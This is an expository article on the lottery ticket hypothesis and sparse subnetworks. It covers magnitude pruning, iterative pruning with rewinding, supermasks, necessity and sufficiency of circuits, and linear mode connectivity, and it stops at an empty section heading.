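# The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis, Supermasks and Sparse Subnetworks in Trained Neural Networks

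## What is a sparse subnetwork, and what would make it essential?

A neural network is a function built from many simple units, and its weights, which are adjustable numbers, determine what it computes. A sparse subnetwork is what remains after most of the weights are deleted. Engineers first deleted weights to save memory and energy. The practice became a scientific subject when researchers found that the remaining part, trained alone, can sometimes match the accuracy of the whole network (the lottery ticket hypothesis), and that even an untrained network contains parts that perform a task far better than chance. A mask that picks out such a part of an untrained network is called a supermask. Both findings bear on whether a trained network's performance depends on one particular small part or could come from many different parts.

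### Weights, masks and pruning

Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. This is often ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The full list of weights is θ, and the network's output on input x is f(x; θ). The network with every weight present is called the dense network.

Before training, a program draws a list of starting weights θ₀ at random from a fixed distribution, often a bell curve around zero. Training then adjusts the weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the program computes the loss L, which measures how wrong the outputs are, on a small random batch of training examples. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that batch and η sets the size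 of the step. After t steps, the weights are θₜ. Two runs on the same data end at different weights because the starting weights and the order of the data are random.

A mask m is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, and m ⊙ θ multiplies each weight in θ by its mask entry. If θ = (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −1.2) and m = (1, 0, 0, 1), then m ⊙ θ = (0.8, 0, 0, −1.2). This mask keeps two of the four weights, so the subnetwork has 50% of weights remaining. A network with a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible masks, which is too many to try, so we need a rule for choosing one.

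The usual rule, magnitude pruning, ranks the trained weights by absolute value and deletes the smallest. It would pick exactly the mask above. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) counts it among the simplest and most effective schemes. Trained weights usually cluster around zero, so the rule can remove most of them while each deletion changes the sums inside the network only a little. It is still a rule of thumb, because it uses no data, and a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on an input that is nearly always zero.

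Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, made the method popular for modern networks. They trained a network, deleted every weight below a threshold, and continued training the remaining weights from their existing values. On AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, this left 6.7 million weights (11%) with no loss of accuracy. Several rounds of pruning and retraining removed more weights than a single round, which achieved only a fivefold reduction. Without retraining, they could delete only about half the weights before losing accuracy. The 11% subnetwork matches AlexNet's accuracy only after further training, so its accuracy is poor evidence about which weights AlexNet was using before pruning.

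### Three experiments with a mask

The same mask can be used in three different experiments, and the claim that "a small subnetwork matches the full one" could describe any of them.

A researcher can mask the trained network and run it without further training, computing f(x; m ⊙ θₜ). If accuracy holds, the surviving weights, at their trained values, can do the task without the rest. This experiment gives the most direct evidence about the trained network. Research on circuits, the parts of a model that carry out one narrow task, mostly takes this form, though it often masks whole units or the connections between them instead of single weights. A failure is harder to interpret because the surviving weights were trained alongside the ones now removed. The sums they feed forward may just be the wrong size, which a little retraining might fix.

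In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network from its initial weights θ₀, pruned the smallest weights, rewound the rest to their values in θ₀, and trained the resulting subnetwork, m ⊙ θ₀, with the mask fixed. They called the subnetwork a winning ticket if it matched the dense network's accuracy in no more training steps. As a control, they kept the mask but drew new random weights, and those networks did worse. A winning ticket shows that the subnetwork can learn the task from those initial weights, but not that the dense network relied on the same connections. The retrained subnetwork may also compute its answers differently from the dense network, because the second training run can produce a new solution.

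The remaining possibility is to mask a network that was never trained and run f(x; m ⊙ θ₀) directly. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An untrained network classifies about 10% of the digits correctly, about the same as guessing. Applying a magnitude-pruning mask to the same random weights raised accuracy to nearly 40%. The remaining weights were unchanged, so the improvement had to come from the choice of which weights to delete. That choice still depended on training, because the mask was computed from the final weights of a trained copy. The experiment is evidence about what random weights contain and how much information a mask can carry, but it shows little about how a trained network uses its weights.

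The terms in the literature only partly follow these distinctions. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "winning ticket" for a subnetwork that needs training and "strong lottery ticket" for one that performs well without it. Accuracy with and without training can differ widely, even under the same pruning rule. Zhou and colleagues got 40% accuracy on untrained weights with the rule that gave Frankle and Carbin full accuracy after retraining.

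### Sufficient, necessary, unique

To find out what a trained network depends on, we first choose a behaviour, such as correct answers on some set of inputs, and a pass mark for it. A subnetwork is sufficient if the network still passes when only that subnetwork is kept, f(x; m ⊙ θ). It is necessary if the network fails when only that subnetwork is deleted, f(x; (1 − m) ⊙ θ). It is unique if no other subnetwork is sufficient.

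The definition of uniqueness should compare only minimal subnetworks, meaning those with no smaller part that is also sufficient. Without this restriction the definition is useless, because adding one harmless weight to a sufficient subnetwork produces a second sufficient subnetwork. Minimality is also needed because, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out, the full model is trivially both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, which explains nothing.

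A part of a network can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. If the only path from input to output runs through two weights in sequence, deleting either one breaks the path, but neither is a path by itself. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how four language models distinguish living from non-living things. The circuits that sufficed for the task were often large and spread out, but disabling just the 20 highest-ranked connections cut the score for reproducing the model's behaviour below 0.1 in all four models. This result shows that those 20 connections are necessary, but not that they are sufficient.

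Whether a subnetwork counts as necessary also depends on how it is deleted. A mask sets weights to zero, while many circuit studies instead replace a unit's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set 12 neurons of a small language model to zero while it answered questions about capital cities, and the model's margin for the right answer fell by 27%. When Yavuz instead gave the same neurons their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The model needed the nearly constant signal these neurons put out, but there was no sign that the signal carried information about the particular city. Zeroing the neurons would not have been enough to show this.

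### Two hidden units

The smallest network that shows the difference between these ideas has one input, x, and two hidden units that do the same thing. Its task is to decide whether x is positive.

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = 0.5·h₁ + 0.5·h₂

The network answers "positive" when y > 0. There are only four ways to keep or delete the units:

| Units kept | y when x > 0 | y when x ≤ 0 | Answers |
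|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | x | 0 | all correct |
| h₁ only | 0.5x | 0 | all correct |
| h₂ only | 0.5x | 0 | all correct |
| neither | 0 | 0 | wrong for every positive x |

So h₁ is sufficient, but it is neither necessary nor unique, because h₂ can produce the network's answers without it. The pair together is sufficient and necessary but not minimal. Someone who found h₁ by pruning would be right that it can produce those answers but wrong to call it *the* mechanism behind them.

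Deleting one unit at a time leads to the opposite error. Each deletion leaves every answer correct, so neither unit seems to matter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Two children throw stones that strike a bottle at the same moment. Either stone would have broken the bottle without the other, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither stone broke it. Testing combinations of units solves this problem, but the number of combinations doubles with every added unit.

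Mueller also cautions against taking the analogy too far, because parts of a real network usually add to one another's effects, so deleting one has a detectable effect. Even here, deleting a unit halves y, even if the final answer doesn't change. Whether the units count as redundant depends on how far y is above the threshold for the answer, which varies with the input. Suppose the network answered "positive" only when y > 1. At x = 3, either unit alone gives y = 1.5, so the answer is the same as with both. At x = 1.5, the pair gives 1.5 but a single unit gives 0.75, so both are necessary.

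If the weights into and out of h₁ in this network are very slightly larger than those of h₂, magnitude pruning within each layer to 50% of weights remaining will always keep h₁. A researcher who repeated the procedure would get the same subnetwork every time and might conclude that it is unique, even though pruning kept h₁ only because its weights were slightly larger.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the language model GPT-2 small, uses almost the same thought experiment, in which two identical circuits run side by side and the model succeeds if either does. Finding one of them reproduces the behaviour but gives an incomplete account of it. The study also found redundancy in GPT-2 small itself. It identified a group of attention heads (components that move information between words) that copied the correct name into the model's answer. When all of those heads were disabled,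 the model's preference for the correct name dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This differs slightly from the two-unit network, where both units are always at work, because some of the backup heads began copying only once the main ones were disabled.

### When both tests pass

A part that passes both tests, sufficient when kept and fatal when deleted, may not be the only mechanism, but under one condition every other sufficient subnetwork must share parts with it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a pass mark monotonic if adding parts to a working subnetwork never breaks it. Under that condition, a set of parts is necessary exactly when it overlaps every sufficient subnetwork, because if it missed one, the network would still pass after the deletion. So if two sufficient subnetworks share no parts, neither is necessary.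 The size of the smallest necessary set is a rough measure of redundancy. It is 1 where there is a single point of failure, and 2 in the two-unit network.

Real networks need not meet the condition, because parts can interfere. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. It combines the parts by exclusive-or (XOR), which returns 1 when an odd number of their outputs are 1. One part computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the last is always 0. Duplicates cancel, so the whole network outputs x₂. The part that computes x₂ is sufficient alone. A pair made of one x₁ part and one x₁ XOR x₂ part is also sufficient, and it shares nothing with the single part. Deleting either mechanism from the full network makes the output 0 on every input, so each is necessary as well as sufficient, even though neither is unique.

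Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for subnetworks that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They found one, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two subnetworks have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, share only 96, and both choose the right name every time. Yet removing either from the model reduces accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. The cause might be the shared connections or interference from what remains. In either case, a researcher who had found only one of the subnetworks, and had tested both how it performs alone and how the model performs without it, would have had good reason to stop searching.

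### One mechanism or many

The central question about sparse subnetworks is whether a trained network has one essential mechanism for what it does or many interchangeable ones. A part of the network is an essential mechanism for a behaviour if it is sufficient for that behaviour and the behaviour fails without it. Several parts are interchangeable mechanisms if each is sufficient for the behaviour but none is necessary.

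Chen and colleagues argue that most research on circuits has tacitly assumed the former, and that the assumption is false. But there is some evidence for it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with nearly all weights forced to zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching quotation mark, they isolated very small circuits. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance, and deleting only the circuit ruined it. These circuits are about the clearest candidates for essential mechanisms so far, but they come from models built to have few spare connections, and the XOR network shows that passing both tests doesn't rule out a rival circuit.

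How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of a network can be unique, and allow that someone who only wants to predict or steer the network's behaviour may not need uniqueness. Compression doesn't need it either, since any sufficient subnetwork will serve. Removing a behaviour is a harder case. For example, deleting h₁ from the two-unit network changes none of its answers.

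## What did the original lottery ticket experiments find?

Frankle and Carbin set out to explain training rather than to compress networks. They asked why training needs a large network when a much smaller one can represent the same solution. Engineers could already prune 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but small networks trained from random weights usually did worse.

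In an early version of their work, Frankle and Carbin trained small networks to compute the XOR of two binary inputs. Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR exactly, but in 1,000 training runs from random weights, only 17.6% of two-unit networks reached zero loss, compared with 92.9% of ten-unit networks. Frankle and Carbin then pruned the trained ten-unit networks down to two units, reset those units to their original starting weights, and trained them alone. Of these networks, 79.4% reached zero loss. The surviving pairs had started from unusually good weights, and Frankle and Carbin proposed that large networks in general contain small parts that happen to start with such weights.

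### The hypothesis

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialized dense network contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone from its own initial weights, matches the dense network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps.

The formal version needs a way to decide when a network has finished learning. Frankle and Carbin used validation loss, which is the loss on examples held out from training. It falls at first and then rises once the network begins to overfit, so its lowest point is a natural place to stop. Suppose the dense network f(x; θ₀) reaches that point at step j, with test accuracy a. The subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), trained with the mask m fixed, reaches its own lowest point at step j′ with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask m exists for which

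j′ ≤ j,  a′ ≥ a,  and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| is the number of weights in the dense network.

The hypothesis is that a suitable mask exists, and it includes no method for finding one. A failed search is therefore weak evidence against it, because any practical method tries very few of the possible masks. The subnetwork also only has to match the dense network that the experimenter trained, which is easy if that network was trained badly.

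### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin searched for tickets with a procedure now known as iterative magnitude pruning (IMP):

1. Draw random initial weights θ₀ and save a copy. Start with a mask m that keeps everything.
2. Train the network m ⊙ θ₀.
3. Among the weights that remain, find the 20% with the smallest absolute values and set their mask entries to 0.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values in θ₀.
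5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the subnetwork is small enough.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so k rounds leave 0.8ᵏ of the original weights. Seven rounds leave 0.8⁷ ≈ 21%, and fifteen leave 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5%. Frankle and Carbin's published figures for their first network are 21.1% and 3.6%, because they pruned its small output layer at half the rate to avoid cutting off the output units.

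Step 4 distinguishes IMP from the earlier method of Han and colleagues, who continued training from the already trained weights. Frankle and Carbin also tried keeping the trained values between rounds and resetting them only once, at the end. Resetting in every round preserved accuracy and learning speed down to smaller network sizes.

IMP takes fifteen full training runs to produce a mask that keeps 3.6% of the weights, and a sixteenth to train the ticket. It therefore shows, after the fact, that a small network could have learned the task, but it doesn't save any training. The 2018 experiments stayed with small image datasets because IMP needs so much compute.

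### Results on small networks

The first test used Lenet-300-100, a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and about 266,000 weights, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With 21.1% of the weights remaining, the subnetwork reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the dense network. Further pruning slowed learning, but with 13.5% remaining, accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points higher than the dense network's. With 3.6% remaining, or roughly 9,500 weights, the subnetwork matched the dense network in both speed and accuracy.

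The gains were larger on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Here Frankle and Carbin used three convolutional networks, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, named for their number of convolutional layers. These layers slide small filters of shared weights across the image.

| Network | Greatest speed-up in reaching lowest validation loss | Largest gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
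| Conv-2 | 3.5 times (8.8% of weights remaining) | 3.4 points (4.6% remaining) |
| Conv-4 | 3.5 times (9.2% remaining) | 3.5 points (11.1% remaining) |
| Conv-6 | 2.5 times (15.1% remaining) | 3.3 points (26.4% remaining) |

All three stayed more accurate than the dense network until only about 2% of the weights were left. The speed-ups are measured in training steps. A ticket that needs a third of the steps won't necessarily finish in a third of the time, because ordinary hardware gains little speed when the remaining weights are scattered through the network.

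The tickets' higher accuracy on new images is a little surprising, because both the dense networks and all but the most heavily pruned tickets eventually fit their training data perfectly. Frankle and Carbin suggest that the dense network has more capacity than the task needs and overfits, that an extremely pruned network has too little, and that the best size is somewhere in between.

### The reinitialization control

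A ticket consists of a mask and a set of initial weights, and either could explain its success. The reinitialization control separates their effects by keeping the mask and drawing new weights from the same distribution.

On Lenet, the tickets learned faster as pruning went on, but the reinitialized networks learned more slowly. With 21% of weights remaining, the reinitialized networks took 2.51 times as long as the ticket to reach their lowest validation loss, and their accuracy was half a percentage point lower. They began to fall behind the dense network at about this size, while the tickets kept up with it until 2.9%. A ticket and its reinitialized version have the same connections, so the difference has to come from the starting weights, which is the basis for the conclusion that structure alone is not enough.

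Frankle and Carbin also trained networks with a random mask of the same size. On Lenet, the reinitialized tickets beat the randomly masked networks, probably because the edges of an MNIST image are blank and a good mask drops the connections from those pixels. In the convolutional networks, there was no significant difference between IMP's mask and a random one once the original weights were gone. Reinitialization gave a less clear result at moderate sparsity, where reinitialized versions of Conv-2 and Conv-4 kept their accuracy or even improved.

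Frankle and Carbin found that in Lenet, the weights that ended up in the ticket had moved further during the dense network's training than the other weights. This is evidence against the idea that the original weights help because they start close to their final values. Frankle and Carbin acknowledge that the comparison is biased, because pruning by final size favours weights that grew. Later experiments tried to establish which aspect of the initial weights matters, such as their signs or their exact values.

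More recent work suggests that the control somewhat understates how well the mask works. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order. We can swap two of them, along with their connections, and the network computes the same function. So if unit 7 learns to detect vertical edges in one training run, a different unit may do so in the next, and a mask fitted to the first run will prune the wrong connections in the second. Adnan, Jain and colleagues corrected for this in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025). They trained two dense networks from different random weights, matched up the units that responded most similarly to the same images, and rearranged the first network's mask to fit the second.

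On new weights, the rearranged mask did better than the unaltered one but worse than the original ticket. In a small residual network (one with connections that skip layers) trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of weights remaining, the original ticket reached 91.2% accuracy, the rearranged mask 89.4%, and the unaltered mask 88.7%. The rearranged mask came closer to the original ticket in wider networks, where the units are easier to match. So part of the original weights' apparent advantage came from the mask being lined up with the right units. But these experiments started from partly trained weights. Neither the original ticket nor the rearranged mask worked well when training started from completely untrained weights.

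### Trouble with deeper networks

In 2018, Frankle and Carbin tested two networks closer to those in practical use: VGG-19, with 20 million weights, and a small residual network they call Resnet-18, with 271,000. For both, they pruned the convolutional layers together, comparing weights across all of them. The first convolutional layer of VGG-19 has only 1,728 weights and the last has 2.35 million, so pruning every layer to 3.5% of its weights would leave about 60 in the first and create a bottleneck.

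The standard learning rate for VGG-19 and Resnet-18, meaning the step size η at the start of training, was 0.1. IMP found no winning tickets in either network at that rate, and on VGG-19 the subnetworks did no better than reinitialized ones. When the rate was lowered to 0.01, the subnetworks again outperformed reinitialized ones. The best Resnet-18 tickets reached 89.5% accuracy, which matched a dense network trained at the same low rate but fell short of the 90.5% that the dense network reached at the standard rate. On VGG-19, the subnetworks trained at the low rate came within a percentage point of the dense network's accuracy but didn't match it.

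Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero over the first several thousand steps, partly solved this problem. With 10,000 steps of warmup to 0.1, VGG-19 had winning tickets down to 1.5% of weights remaining. With warmup to 0.03, Resnet-18 had them down to 11.8%, and those with 27.1% of weights remaining reached the 90.5% accuracy of the dense network trained at the standard rate. But at 0.1, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in Resnet-18 at any setting they tried, with or without warmup.

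Frankle and Carbin had no explanation for this at the time, and later work reports the same limit. In their later summary of the project, they report trainable subnetworks at initialization only in small networks, and early in training in larger ones. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) likewise states that such subnetworks exist after a short period of dense training, but that nobody has shown they exist in general at random initialization. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) still describes IMP as failing on deeper models unless it rewinds the weights to a point slightly after initialization.

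### Can pruned networks learn from fresh weights?

Frankle and Carbin argued that the original weights are crucial, but at about the same time Liu, Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018). They took networks that various methods had pruned, gave them new random weights and trained them from scratch. Most of the methods were structured, meaning that they remove whole channels or layers and leave a smaller but otherwise ordinary network. For these, new random weights did as well as the weights inherited from the large trained network, and often better.

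Lottery tickets come from unstructured pruning, which deletes individual weights, and results for this kind of pruning were mixed. On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 with 20% of its convolutional weights remaining reached 93.7% accuracy when trained from fresh weights, slightly above the dense network's 93.5%. But on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a residual network with 40% of its weights remaining did better when training continued from its inherited weights. It reached 76.1% that way, compared with 74.9% from fresh weights, even though training from fresh weights used a longer schedule.

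Frankle and Carbin replied that both findings could be right at different levels of sparsity. They had reproduced the VGG-19 result with 20% of weights remaining. They argued that the starting weights do matter with heavier pruning, because their VGG-19 tickets still worked with 1.5% of weights remaining, while the same masks with fresh weights were much less accurate. On this view, a very oversized network can lose most of its weights, restart from scratch and still learn because it has so many weights to spare.

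Liu and colleagues' results with 5% of weights remaining fit this only if "moderate" sparsity can mean different levels for different networks. At that sparsity, VGG-19 did well from fresh weights, reaching 93.6% accuracy after extended training, but a 110-layer residual network reached only 91.6%, compared with 95.0% for the dense version. The difference makes sense because 5% of VGG-19 is about a million weights, nearly four times as many as in the whole of Frankle and Carbin's Resnet-18.

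Sparsity doesn't settle the whole disagreement, though, because the two groups had also mostly trained at different learning rates. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the original initial weights with fresh ones directly, at both rates, on CIFAR-10. These are some of their results for networks pruned in a single round (test accuracy in %):

| Network and weights remaining | Learning rate | Dense network | Subnetwork, original initial weights | Subnetwork, fresh weights |
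|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 5% | 0.1 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| VGG-16, 5% | 0.01 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| ResNet-50, 20% | 0.1 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| ResNet-50, 20% | 0.01 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 89.7 |

The original weights helped only at the low learning rate, which gave worse results overall. With VGG-16, a subnetwork trained from fresh weights at the high rate beat the ticket trained at the low rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps leave the weights near where they began, so the starting point matters more. With ResNet-50 at the high rate, the original weights had no advantage over fresh ones, but both subnetworks performed well below the dense network.

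In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) attributed much of the dispute to undertrained dense networks. In one example, they trained a small residual network at a low learning rate for 78 epochs, or passes through the data. The dense network reached 88.0% accuracy and the pruned one 87.1%, close enough for the pruned network to look like a winning ticket. After 160 epochs, the figures were 89.6% and 87.4%, so the gap had grown from 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. At a higher learning rate of 0.1, the dense network reached 92.3%.

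Ma and colleagues then proposed a stricter test. On CIFAR-10, a ticket had to come within half a point of the dense network trained at its best learning rate, and beat the same subnetwork with fresh weights, trained at any rate, by more than half a point. They found no clear cases and only two borderline ones. When they compared the ticket and dense network at the same rate, as the original experiments did, they found tickets in most networks on small datasets and none on ImageNet. The main evidence for the hypothesis at high learning rates is Frankle and Carbin's VGG-19 tickets with warmup, which matched a dense network trained at the high rate and clearly beat fresh weights. The hypothesis therefore has good support for small networks and low learning rates, but it remains unproven for dense networks in general at initialization.

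### The conjecture about training

Frankle and Carbin also proposed, as an untested conjecture, that large networks train well because "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". A larger network contains more subnetworks, so it has a better chance of including a well-initialized one, just as buying more tickets improves the odds in a lottery.

IMP tests only the hypothesis, not the conjecture, though the two are easily confused. The conjecture concerns what happens inside the dense network while all of its weights are training at once. If it were true, a dense network's performance would depend on one particular part that was favoured from the start, and winning tickets would be natural candidates for essential mechanisms. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, objects that the original experiments never demonstrate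 SGD "finding" a ticket.

*exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, a survey on the Alignment Forum, accepts the hypothesis and leaves the conjecture open. It reports researcher John Wentworth's objection that pruning is itself powerful optimization. Deleting the other weights changes what the remaining units compute, so a subnetwork that works well after pruning may not have been doing anything useful while it was part of the dense network.

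The conjecture is hard to judge from the XOR experiment's success rates alone, which are compatible with it but don't confirm it. Ten hidden units contain 45 different pairs. If each pair had an independent 17.6% chance of success, and one good pair were enough, training would fail about once in 6,000 runs (0.824⁴⁵ ≈ 0.00016). Training actually failed in 7% of runs. But pairs that share a unit aren't independent. Counting only five pairs with no unit in common gives a predicted success rate of 62%, well below the 93% observed.

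Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, tested more directly whether containing a winning ticket is enough for a network to train successfully. They trained small networks with four hidden units to imitate another network of the same size, and kept the initial weights of those that succeeded perfectly. These initial weights were winning tickets by construction. They then added one extra unit with random weights and trained all five units together. Only about 65% of these runs succeeded. The extra unit changes the network's errors, which changes the gradients that the other four units receive.

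Martinelli and colleagues also measured how the failure rate falls as networks get wider. If a four-unit network fails with probability p₀, and subnetworks succeed or fail independently, then an eight-unit network, which contains 70 groups of four, should fail with probability at most p₀⁷⁰. The measured failure rate fell far more slowly. In a third experiment, on Conv-6, they restored some of the pruned connections around a ticket, with weights chosen to oppose its first training step, and accuracy dropped. Because those weights were chosen to interfere, the result is weak evidence about ordinary training, but the experiment with one added unit used ordinary random weights.

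These results are evidence against the literal lottery, in which one good subnetwork guarantees success whatever surrounds it. They don't exclude a weaker version, in which well-initialized parts have a better chance of shaping the final solution. Martinelli and colleagues instead favour the explanation that size helps because extra units add directions in which the weights can move, so training can escape poor solutions where a smaller network would get stuck. If so, a large network can train well without containing a winning ticket at the start.

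## Why do larger networks have to be rewound to a point after initialization?

The original method fails clearly on ResNet-50, a residual network with 25.5 million weights, trained on ImageNet. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) pruned the network to 30% of its weights, reset the surviving weights to their initial values and trained the subnetwork. The subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the dense network. The pruning mask with fresh random weights reached 73.4%, and a random mask of the same size reached 73.1%, so the pruning mask and the initial weights together improved accuracy by only about half a point.

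The same thing happened with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the small residual network that Frankle and Carbin had mistakenly called Resnet-18. At the standard learning rate, with 16.8% of weights remaining, the IMP subnetwork was 3.2 points less accurate than the dense network and no more accurate than a subnetwork with a random mask. A lower learning rate or warmup closed the gap, as it had in 2018. Both changes make the early training steps smaller, which suggested that the pruned networks failed because they were too sensitive to noise early in training.

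### Instability analysis

The noise in question is SGD noise, which comes from the random order of the training data and from data augmentation, the random changes made to each image, such as flipping it. Frankle and colleagues measured its effect with a procedure they call instability analysis:

1. Train a network for k steps, which gives the weights θₖ. If k = 0, these are the initial weights.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end with different SGD noise. Call the results θ¹ and θ².
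3. Mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions, αθ¹ + (1 − α)θ², with α running from 0 to 1. Each mixture is a complete network on the straight line between the two copies.
4. Measure the error E of every mixture and find the highest.

The error barrier is the amount by which this highest error exceeds the average error of the two copies:

barrier = max over α of E(αθ¹ + (1 − α)θ²) − ½[E(θ¹) + E(θ²)]

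If the copies have errors of 8% and 9%, and the worst mixture has an error of 40%, the barrier is 31.5 percentage points. Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. A mode is a solution that training settles into. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 values of α, averaged the barrier over nine combinations of initial weights and noise, and called a network stable at step k if the average was below 2%.

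Averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a bad one. Suppose a network has two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and outputs the first minus the second, which equals x. Its input weights and output weights are both (1, −1). A second network computes the same function with the two units swapped, so both sets of weights are (−1, 1). Halfway along the straight line between the two networks, every weight is zero, so the output is 0 for every input. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of low error between separately trained networks, but requiring the path to be straight is much stricter.

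### When dense networks become stable

Only the small MNIST network, Lenet, was stable at initialization. For every other network, error in the middle of the line between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though both had started from identical weights. The solution a larger network reaches therefore depends on the order of its training data as well as its initial weights.

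This changes early in training. Dense ResNet-20 became stable at step 2,000, about 3% of the way through, and dense ResNet-50 at epoch 18 of 90. Copies made later have less time left to drift apart, which could make the network look more stable than it is. Frankle and colleagues checked this on ResNet-20 and on VGG-16, a network similar to VGG-19, by giving every pair of copies a full-length training run, and the barriers were the same.

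Stable copies can still end training with very different weights. When two copies of ResNet-20 were made at step 2,000, the distance between their final weights was more than half the distance the network travels over its whole training. Linear mode connectivity therefore shows that two networks lie in the same low-error region, but not that their weights are close.

### Rewinding

If training is most sensitive to noise at the very start, one remedy is to start the subnetwork a little later. Frankle and colleagues changed one step of IMP. After each round of training and pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their values at step k of the dense network's training instead of their initial values. This is called rewinding, and it produces the subnetwork m ⊙ θₖ. They then also ran instability analysis on the subnetworks.

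| Network | Weights remaining in subnetwork | Dense network stable from | IMP subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 16.8% | step 2,000 (3%) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 30% | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 30% | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

The subnetworks matched the dense network's accuracy from about the same rewinding point where they became stable. They became stable no later than the dense networks did, and much earlier in ResNet-50. Neither randomly pruned subnetworks of these four networks nor IMP masks with fresh weights were stable or accurate at any rewinding point tested. A little training therefore isn't enough to make just any sparse network trainable.

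Rewinding also let subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 fit all of their training examples, which they couldn't do when they started from initialization. So the original failure was at least partly a failure of optimization.

Trained copies of a stable subnetwork also make more similar predictions. When Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of the ResNet-20 subnetwork from initialization, the copies disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. When trained from a stable rewinding point, they disagreed on about 350. Some of that drop is automatic, because more accurate networks have fewer errors to disagree about. But disagreement also fell as a share of the maximum possible at each level of accuracy, from 50% to 21%.

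These results are stronger than the 2018 ones in one respect, because the subnetworks match a dense network trained in the standard way, without a lower learning rate or warmup. Even Ma and colleagues, who found almost no winning tickets under their stricter test, report that rewinding produced better subnetworks than resetting to initialization on networks from ResNet-20 to ResNet-50.

### Three ranges of sparsity

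For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues repeated the analysis at many levels of sparsity. They counted a subnetwork as matching if it came within 0.2 points of the dense network's accuracy, and found three ranges:

| What reaches the dense network's accuracy | ResNet-20, weights remaining | VGG-16, weights remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Even randomly pruned subnetworks | above 80% | above 16.8% |
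| Only IMP subnetworks | 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% |
| Nothing tested | below 13.4% | below 1.2% |

In the top range, the network has so many spare weights that it hardly matters which ones we delete. Where this range ends depends heavily on the network. With 20% of the weights remaining, VGG-16 doesn't need a good mask, but ResNet-20 does. This fits Liu and colleagues' mixed results with fresh weights. A subnetwork that matches the dense network is only evidence for the lottery ticket hypothesis if a random mask of the same size would not have matched it.

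The link between stability and accuracy holds only within part of the middle range, from 51.2% to 13.4% of weights remaining in ResNet-20 and from 6.9% to 1.5% in VGG-16. Lightly pruned subnetworks can match the dense network without being stable. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that a network with 80% of its weights remaining still has many good solutions, so noise can push training from one to another without harm. A very sparse network presumably has fewer. In the bottom range, error still falls once the subnetworks become stable, but not far enough to match the dense network.

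### Making training stable from the start

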